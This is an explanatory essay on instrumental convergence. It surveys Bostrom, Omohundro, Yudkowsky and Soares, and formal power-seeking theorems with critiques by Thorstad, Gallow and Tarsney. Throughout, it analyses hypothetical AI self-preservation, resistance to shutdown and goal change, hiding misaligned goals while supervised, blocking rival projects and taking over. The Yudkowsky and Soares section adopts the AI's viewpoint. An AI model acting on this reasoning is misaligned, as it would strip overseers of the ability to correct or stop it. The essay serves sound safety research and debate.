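# Why a superintelligent AI might seek physical manipulators, block rival AI projects and protect itself

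## Final goals, instrumental subgoals and the origin of the three claims

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one yet, but writers on AI safety have argued since the 2000s that some of its behaviour is predictable, because agents with very different aims need many of the same things to achieve them. They predict, among other things, that a superintelligence would try to gain manipulators, stop rival projects and protect itself. A manipulator is anything through which an agent changes the physical world, such as a robot, a machine, a factory or a person acting on its instructions. A rival project is any effort, by humans or AI, that could produce a superintelligence with different goals. Self-protection means keeping the AI's operation, resources and goals safe from shutdown, damage or change.

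### Goals and the things that serve them

The predictions apply to goal-directed agents, which choose among actions by what they expect those actions to bring about. The standard mathematical model gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the better the outcome serves the agent's goal. The expected utility of a plan is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the plan is to lead to each outcome. The agent picks the plan with the highest average. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, at one unit of utility per clip, and has two plans:

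- Bend wire with the tool it already has, certain to yield 100 clips: 1.0 × 100 = 100.
- Build a clip-making machine first, with an 80% chance of 1,000 clips and a 20% chance of none: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800.

The agent builds the machine even though its utility function doesn't include machines. Paperclips are its final goal, meaning that it wants them for their own sake. The machine is an instrumental subgoal, meaning that the agent wants it as a means to something else. "Wants" here describes which outcomes the agent's choices favour and implies nothing about feelings. If bending clips by hand came to yield more of them, the agent would abandon the machine at once.

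Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same instrumental subgoals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a half-formal version. Write U for a utility function and π for a plan. The agent's choice is then

π* = argmax E[U | π],

the plan with the highest expected utility. Now take some class of plans X, say all those that involve gathering more matter and energy. X is convergent if π* falls inside X for most choices of U. Arbital sets "most" at 90%, admittedly an arbitrary figure, and counts over utility functions that fit into a short computer program. Nobody has done the counting. The test is whether, given what we believe about the universe, the share looks that high, and philosophers such as Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, dispute how much of the claim survives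 a careful analysis.

### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

The interest in subgoals comes from a second idea, the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom paired with convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, including one as pointless to us as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

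Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a search for good plans can serve any goal. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent mind would not necessarily discover what is morally right and feel bound by it. Even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. This is partly a matter of definition, but the definition suits the question of what a system will do, because planning skill is what lets a system affect the world. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for a complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

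The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which AI designs are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* stresses that it does not predict what engineers will build; the possible designs include both paperclip-makers and nice AIs. The thesis also contradicts the view that any AI, whatever its design, ends up valuing only its own survival.

If intelligence does not fix goals, we cannot infer a system's goals from the fact that it is superintelligent. Bostrom still sees three ways to predict its behaviour. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they intended, we can base our prediction on that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. If neither applies, we can work out what would be useful for a wide range of goals and expect the system to pursue that. This method does not require knowing the system's goals, and it should work better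 for more intelligent systems, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

Arbital compares the method to landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. A visitor who couldn't tell what the structure was for could still infer that somebody had built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with making cars, computers or nearly anything else. This reasoning predicts the kinds of subgoals an agent will pursue, but not the details. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue them in ways that do not readily occur to us, much as a spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will win without knowing its next move.

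### From Minsky to Bostrom

The best-known early example is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In the story, an AI has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It finds its computers inadequate and takes over the Earth's resources to build more. The discussion site LessWrong has an entry on the story, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits it only "possibly" to Minsky. In that version, the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The AI isn't hostile to people, but its problem is hard and its goal includes no reason to stop gathering hardware.

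Researchers have since set an AI to work on this problem. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes how a staff member told its model Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved a longstanding bound on a related quantity. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day.

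Nothing like Minsky's scenario happened. The proof did not take a planet's worth of computers, so an AI working on it had little to gain from seizing them. That weakens the example more than the argument, which concerns a system that could take over vast resources and would achieve its goal better by doing so. Claude also worked with a person. In a statement reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes how he guided the work to the right setting before the model outpaced him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, took the proof as a warning about capability. In a comment that Mowshowitz also reprints, he expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI.

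Moving from a story about one goal to a general claim required a general model of an agent. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, places this change in the 2000s, when work on AI risk took up decision theory and began to treat AI systems as agents that maximise expected value. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general claim in those terms in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year. He argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, he wrote, will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, they will model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour. Almost all will guard those functions against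 modification, and guard the mechanism that measures their success against corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro was writing for designers, who in his view can counteract a drive once they know to expect it.

Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that people sometimes resist through willpower. He points out that most people file a tax return every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble with everything else. His 2012 paper lists five instrumental subgoals, which reappear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

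| Instrumental subgoal | Why it would help with most final goals |
| --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on acting for its goal |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present final goals will go on working for them |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs |
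| Resource acquisition | With mature technology, matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal |

Bostrom regards preserving one's goals as more basic than self-preservation. Software can copy itself and change bodies, so losing one running copy need not matter much if others with the same goals carry on. A summary of his 2014 book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives another reason: an agent's need to survive depends heavily on its final goal, while its need to keep that goal intact does not.

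### How manipulators and rivals follow from the list

Self-protection covers the table's first two entries and the defence of any resources the agent holds. The table has no entry for seeking manipulators or preventing rivals, so writers who predict these behaviours have to derive them.

The argument that a superintelligent AI might seek physical manipulators starts from resource acquisition and technological perfection, both of which Bostrom considers useful because they make physical construction easier. An agent that would do better with more matter and energy needs a physical means of collecting them, such as a drill, a truck or a person with a shovel. An AI that exists as software on other people's computers may control none of these, so it has a reason to gain control of some before it can gather anything else. Technological perfection then gives it a reason to improve the manipulators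 it has. Bostrom's examples of technologies that a superintelligence would probably want are extreme kinds of manipulators, including von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Self-preservation gives an AI a reason to seek manipulators more directly, since someone or something has to repair its computers and fuel the power stations that supply them.

The case for preventing rivals also draws on several entries. A second superintelligence with different goals could use up matter and energy that the first would have used. Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already secured everything within reach. A rival could also destroy the first agent or rewrite its goals. Bostrom comes close to this conclusion when he writes that an agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to "eliminate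 potential threats to itself and its goal system". He also writes that the first superintelligence might obtain what later writing calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. It could then become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order with no rival able to challenge it.

The aims of controlling machines and blocking competitors are narrower than the entries they derive from, and narrow aims are harder to establish. Arbital notes that it is difficult to think of a strategy that beats "acquire resources" for most goals, but easy to think of one that beats "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". Each aim therefore has to be better not only than doing nothing, but also than alternatives such as leaving the machines to the people who already run them or coming to terms with the competitor. Bostrom is unsure about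 rivals. He writes that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend", and that this may seriously qualify his examples.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on a new superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are less hesitant. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes all three aims together.

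They imagine a superintelligence that has just come into existence on Earth. Current training methods have left it with anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, which its makers neither foresaw nor chose. None of these is a wish to harm people, and none is best served by people being alive, happy and free. Some are open-ended, which means that more resources can always serve them further. (A satiable goal, by contrast, is one that modest resources can almost fully meet.)

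An agent with open-ended preferences would rather not share the universe, so it prefers a future with as few other superintelligences as possible. Humans have just built one and might build another. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the urgent problem because the AI does not control when that happens, and they think this might force a young AI to act prematurely. The AI also wants to survive, because its goals will probably go unachieved otherwise, and to escape any setting where people could shut it down or rewrite it. It wants technology and infrastructure that do not depend on humans and would keep working through a pandemic or a nuclear explosion. It favours plans that are likely to succeed, which means fast plans, because they leave less time for something to go wrong, and plans in which other agents make few of the decisions.

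Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a footnote that a coalition of superintelligences that had already agreed on how to share the available resources would have the same motive to keep newcomers out. This is their answer to people who hope for a balance among several superintelligences.

This is a thought experiment, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as an exercise in seeing things from the AI's side. Much of it assumes that at least some of the AI's preferences are open-ended and that concern for human beings is not among them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but they think a race to build superintelligence with current methods is unlikely to produce one that does.

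### Instinct, malice and habit

The AI in this picture wants to survive only because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. People, by contrast, evolved a fear of death that operates whether or not staying alive serves anything else they care about. Arbital compares the AI's kind of goal to buying an airline ticket, which passengers do because they want to go somewhere, even if they don't enjoy buying tickets. An agent that values its survival only as a means would give it up for a better means, just as a chess program protects its pawns most of the time but sacrifices one when that makes checkmate more likely. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with identical goals, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself and leave the universe to the other.

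Bostrom, like Yudkowsky and Soares, needs to assume only that the AI is indifferent to people, not that it is malicious in the sense of having a final goal of hurting them. Bostrom remarks that humans might threaten the agent and certainly consist of matter it could use. Indifference also makes good behaviour unreliable. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yielded the most digits, but it would turn on them when something else yielded more.

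From the outside, it is harder to tell whether a system protects itself out of habit or calculation. Today's language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. Nearly all of those people preferred to stay alive, and some wrote stories about machines that fight being switched off. A model might talk or even act self-protectively because text of that sort tends to continue that way, without working out what its survival would achieve. Reinforcement can have a similar effect. In an example from Arbital, a system does better after getting more computing power, training strengthens whatever behaviour came before, and the system repeats that behaviour without understanding why it helped.

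A habit of this kind could do as much damage as an instrumental subgoal in a particular case, but the two should appear under different conditions. An instrumental subgoal should appear under many different final goals and disappear when it no longer helps. A learned habit should depend on how closely the situation resembles the training material, and different training might remove it. Seeing a model resist shutdown once is not enough to tell which of the two caused the resistance. An experimenter has to change what the model would lose by being switched off and see whether the resistance changes too.

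## Does almost any goal lead an agent to the same subgoals?

The predictions about manipulators, rivals and self-protection all depend on instrumental convergence. In his 2012 statement of the idea, Bostrom writes that some things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, and concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Critics have since attacked this inference.

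The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks any argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
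- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Showing that something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Gallow, who also makes this distinction, remarks that a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to go after it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Showing that an agent would pursue something to the point of catastrophe takes even more support. Thorstad very much hopes to receive his salary every month, but far fewer people would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

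Gathering resources might have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This is fair for downsides such as tedium or lost time. But seeking power also carries a risk of failing, which falls as an agent becomes more capable.

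### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace this informal argument with a proof. The best-known attempt comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most later theorems build on it. (An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, models the allocation of resources directly.)

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function, which stands in for the agent's final goal, gives every state a number, and the agent collects that number for each time step it spends there. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where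 γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions. Write V*_R(s, γ) for the total that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards under the reward function R. Then

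POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, since it can no longer do anything about that. The factor in front keeps the figure finite for very patient agents and puts it on the scale of a single step's reward.

For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path shuts it down, which the model represents as a state it can never leave. The other leads to a junction, where the agent can move to a warehouse, a laboratory or a garden and stay for good. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown the agent gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. At the junction it can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4,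 so the junction's POWER is 3/4.

A very patient agent can ignore the reward at the junction, because it passes through only once. It prefers shutdown only if the shutdown state has the highest reward of the four states where it could end up. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers shutdown in one case in four. This result requires patience, because an agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead. It compares shutdown with the junction and picks each in half of cases.

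This calculation relies on a convenient distribution, and designers might instead build agents whose rewards always favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues address this objection by relabelling, which means shuffling which states get which rewards. For example, an agent that favours shutdown might get a reward of 0.9 there and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in the other three states. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four states, and together they form the orbit of the reward function. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them, and another state gets it in the remaining 18. For any four different numbers, the highest reward is split the same way, whichever arrangement one starts from.

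In the theorem, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many members as the alternative is. This counts every member equally, which Turner and colleagues note is a choice, since people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

For larger worlds, the theorem requires that one set of options contain a copy of another. The options on the right contain a copy of those on the left if swapping certain pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. Swapping the rewards of those states then turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, and no two functions turn into the same one. In general, this guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, which is much weaker than the three-to-one majority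 at the fork.

Shutdown usually leaves an agent fewer options than staying on, because it is a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost enters a "game over" state, while a player who survives can settle into thousands of other long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal not to die immediately. This holds even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

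An agent can sometimes do better by passing up power, so the theorem isn't true merely by definition. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, one route leads to three end states and a more direct one leads to two of the same three. The first route has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the direct route is optimal whenever the best end state is one of the two it reaches, which happens in two cases out of three. The agents in the theorem act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely, which real systems do not. Turner and colleagues say their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

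### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but raises three objections to using it in an argument for catastrophe. He calls the first one premise shifting. If an AI already has an aim that would disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it would have such an aim. To explain that, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

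A defender can concede much of this. Avoiding shutdown is part of self-protection, so the theorem still bears directly on that aim, even if it does not establish catastrophe. To extend the argument to manipulators and rivals, the defender has to add that an agent's options grow when it controls machinery and shrink when a competitor appears. Both may well be true, but they are claims about the world that cannot be derived from an abstract diagram of states. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

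Thorstad next objects that an engineer could easily remove the threat. The engineer would replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside still has three, a patient agent with random rewards goes to Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100. The same counting that led the agent to avoid shutdown now leads it to choose something very similar.

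According to Thorstad, the defender can respond in two ways, and both have drawbacks. The defender could accept the result, but would then have to accept that we could solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or the defender could argue that a clever agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and would value them alike. But then we can infer little about whether agents will go to a region from the number of states in it, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relied on that number.

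The second response seems better, and the defender can develop it by supposing that an agent's goals concern the world outside its computer, such as how many paperclips exist or how many patients recover. All the dreams then leave the outside world the same, whereas a running agent can change it in many different ways. If we count only differences that matter to such goals, Dreamland offers no more options than shutdown, and agents should avoid both. The conclusion then depends on an assumption about what AI systems will care about. That assumption is plausible for systems that people build to do useful work, but the argument no longer works if we know nothing about their goals.

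Thorstad's last objection is that relabelling is "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even though 18 other arrangements of its values exist. Those arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. His analogy is a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him eager to rob her, but he was never close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to become one. Thorstad expects a superintelligence with even imperfect training and moral learning to resemble this man.

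To answer this, the defender has to explain where an AI's goals come from. The count of rearrangements is some evidence about the risk if slightly different training would produce very different goals, but almost none if training reliably produces the same goal. The original theorem does not model training, so it cannot settle which is the case.

### Adding the training process

Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents act optimally. It proves that being "retargetable" is enough to produce the same tendency. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices from one set of options to another. This is true of a range of decision procedures, including some that learn from experience.

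Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this result to an agent that learns its goal in training. Training seldom singles out one goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach the end behave identically until someone moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training the "training-compatible goal set". They assume that the agent learns a random goal from this set, then consider a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

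The proof again swaps rewards. Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of 5 and gives 2 to another state that the agent can keep revisiting, and that all future visits to that state, after discounting, count as two visits. Revisiting then yields a total of 4 and shutdown yields 5, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes revisiting worth 10 and shutdown worth 2, so the agent keeps running. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training record just as well as the original.

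If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with n goals that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals avoid shutdown. With three such states, that is three quarters, the same as at the fork. The models differ in that the agent here collects the shutdown reward only once, while at the fork it keeps collecting it forever, which makes shutdown less attractive here relative to staying on.

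This is progress on Thorstad's last objection, because the same training could have produced any of the rearranged goals. But the result relies on the strong assumption that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, so nothing in training affects how it values what comes next. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that this is a simplification and hope future work will relax it, along with the assumptions that the goal is chosen at random, that the discount factor is high and that the agent learns a goal at all.

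For this reason, the theorem doesn't apply to Thorstad's example of the man and the old lady. What the man has learned about helping people carries over to streets he has never seen. A language model trained on text about nearly every human activity may also encounter few situations that are entirely new to it. But nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take control of the world during training. An AI could read about such a chance, or face a simulated one, and still act differently when the chance is real. How well its values would carry over to that case is an empirical question.

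### Gallow's three biases

Gallow uses ordinary decision theory instead of reward functions on states. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. Her desires assign each "world", a complete way that things could go, a number for how well it satisfies her. Gallow samples these numbers at random under three conditions meant to capture our ignorance. The expected number is the same for every world. Each number is as likely to be above that expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. The numbers are also independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

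Gallow then sets a low bar for convergence. If Sia has n options, any option she has a better than 1 in n chance of taking counts as convergent. In a single decision between two acts, random desires make her equally likely to prefer either, so neither meets the bar. A bias can appear only when she has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row, and Gallow finds three such biases.

She leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act certain to produce one particular world has the value of that world, which could be very high or very low. If an act might produce any of a hundred worlds, its value is an average of theirs, which is more likely to fall near the middle. The predictable act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one example with three acts, their probabilities of being the best option are about 38%,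 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she'll later choose between prizes a and b, and changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever prize she prefers. So she compares the better of two worlds with a single world in which she has changed and gets a. When the values she assigns to these three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice in two cases out of three. This supports Bostrom's idea that agents would protect their goals, although Gallow doesn't claim that they would do so in every decision.

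The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Say Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires are chosen at random, the first prize will be her favourite one time in ten, so she usually waits. The fork with the shutdown state has the same structure, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

Gallow argues that a preference for having more future choices can lead an agent to risk her life, even though a dead agent makes no choices. In his example, a game of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round that kills her with a probability of one in six. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more decisions than the safe option does, so if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to play.

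He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better cognition either. Acquiring these does not reliably leave less to chance, because nobody knows in advance what a new technology will do, and Sia can't be sure what she'll choose once she's more intelligent. If she is very disruptive, keeping her alive may make the future harder to predict than ending her life would. Gathering extra resources also hinders some goals. If all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources delays her.

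Gallow is equally cautious about whether the biases he describes would lead Sia to eliminate humanity. People might threaten her desires, but the outcome of trying to kill them would depend on their response, which is hard to predict. A world without people might also present her with fewer decisions. Even if a bias favours an act, the act can still be very improbable. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone says exactly 500 million.

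### Where are the tools?

One reply is that these models leave out the actions the argument is about. Self-improvement, new technology and resources matter because they make later actions more effective, but in the prize game, nothing Sia does on the first day makes her better at getting prizes.

Suppose an agent controls a dial with 101 positions, which starts in the middle. The agent has ten moves of one step each, but it can use its first move to fit a gear that lets each of the other nine cover up to ten steps. It can reach 21 positions without the gear and all 101 with it. If the agent cares only about where the dial ends up, and every position is equally likely to be its goal, the chance that it needs the gear is 80 in 101, or about 79%. It can reach the other 21 positions with or without the gear.

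Gallow's theorem still holds here. An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two final positions, or either of two complete plans for reaching different ones. But nearly all the successful plans share their first step. Instrumental convergence is supposed to predict that step, and comparing complete plans in pairs hides the fact that they share it.

Gallow's partial answer is that Sia may care about what she does along the way as well as where she ends up. She might dislike gears, or prefer calculating digits of pi to stopping to seize the planet. The biases he identifies in her choices also conflict when the technology is uncertain, because there may be more plans that begin with better tools, but their results may be harder to predict.

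His way of sampling desires values each history independently, so how much an agent values one history tells us nothing about how much it values another, even if the two differ only by a speck of dust. Very few recognisable goals are like that. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, values two histories equally if they contain the same number of paperclips. Goals usually group histories by some result, and tools help because they let the agent achieve more results. If AI systems have goals of this sort, more of them should seek resources and technology than Gallow's results suggest. How many more would depend on what an agent must give up to get the tools and how many more results the tools let it achieve.

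### Tarsney's middle position

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis without assuming that rewards accumulate over time. His agents move through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for those outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

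His random agents maximise expected utility, and he assumes little about their goals. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among those outcomes, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and no agent is indifferent to every outcome. He then asks how such an agent chooses between two positions, A and B, when A is more powerful in one of four senses.

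| Sense in which A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
| --- | --- |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers and extends the range in all directions | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and some others | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and extends that range in all directions | Is more likely to choose A |

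Thorstad's complaint about relabelling does not apply to the top two rows, because they do not involve it. If A includes everything B offers, each individual agent can do at least as well at A as at B, whatever its goal.

Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. While it exists, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Gathering free information can't shrink the range of lotteries either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power would extend the range in all directions if they helped with every possible end, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". The point about survival is also idealized, because people might treat an idle AI differently from one they have switched off, and then the two lotteries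 would differ.

Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every such case and still predict what random agents do. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first position, where that outcome has a probability of 0 instead of 1/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't tell which position more agents would prefer without knowing which type of agent is more common.

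The thesis is therefore most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is close to the best possible position for every goal. Tarsney expects most agents with a good chance of it to find it tempting, unless the alternative is already very good or the drawbacks of trying are too great. The thesis may be of little use for predicting what an AI would do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot get near absolute power and trying for it is very risky.

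Tarsney doesn't argue that we should expect real AI systems to have random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he points out that power-seeking doesn't have to be highly likely to be a concern. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

He also distinguishes having power from taking it away from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. The single-agent theorems leave out this contest, but the prediction that an AI would block its rivals depends on it.

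### Agents with more than one goal

All these models combine an agent's concerns into one utility or reward function. Thorstad objects that when an action would help an agent achieve its goals, people too quickly infer that the agent would take it. He says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI might likewise find power useful for many of its goals but refuse to disempower humanity to get it.

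A utility function can represent such scruples, so the objection does not refute the mathematics. The AI's behavior then depends on how much weight each concern carries. Suppose an AI gains one unit of utility for every ton of matter it controls and loses 1,000 units if it disempowers humanity. It will not disempower humanity to gain 500 tons, but it will to gain a billion. A larger penalty would only raise the number of tons needed to outweigh it. If the AI's utility from matter levelled off at 800 units, however, no amount of matter would outweigh the 1,000-unit penalty.

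Thorstad recognises both ways the weights could go wrong. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about people losing control. In "rapid swamping", the agent could realistically pursue some goal so far that the gains outweigh its concern for people. He objects that writers move from ordinary misalignment to these extremes without argument. For example, an AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but gives people no reason to fear it.

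The usual evidence for extreme misalignment comes from training failures. One agent, rewarded when no dry tomatoes were visible, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another was supposed to open chests but learned to favour collecting keys. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research.

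That answer shows that a model can recognise a bad plan even when its instructions mention only one goal. It is weaker evidence of how the model weighs people's objections, because a system can know why people object to something without giving the objection enough weight to stop it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that a misaligned system would act as people prefer for as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. If so, good answers under supervision would be likely whether or not the system's values were sound. Thorstad grants that an AI with such goals would have reason to hide them. This does not show that a system is hiding them, and he is right that someone who claims catastrophic misalignment needs to show more than that it is possible.

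An agent might also be averse to seeking power in itself, just as some people wouldn't steal no matter what they gained. Tarsney thinks this means we couldn't be certain that an agent would seek power. But if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power would be no more likely than a fondness for it, and agents might still lean towards power on balance. Designers hope to make the aversion much more likely. If they succeed, calculations that assume random goals won't apply to their systems.

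### The conditions the argument needs

None of these results shows that intelligence alone makes an agent seek power. The agent also has to pursue goals fairly consistently, and the goals have to concern results in the world. At least one should be open-ended, so that extra resources keep helping. Sia's errand for milk is not open-ended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the term "broadly-scoped" goals, and its argument for power-seeking starts from the claim that advanced systems will probably have some misaligned goals of this kind.

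The agent also needs a long horizon. Building a tool or a factory, or escaping, takes time away from the goal, so it is worthwhile only if the agent gives enough weight to the future. In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the share of goals for which an agent avoids shutdown grows with the discount factor, the weight placed on future rewards, because more states become worth revisiting. An agent that is impatient or whose task ends soon may have no use for power it would gain only next year.

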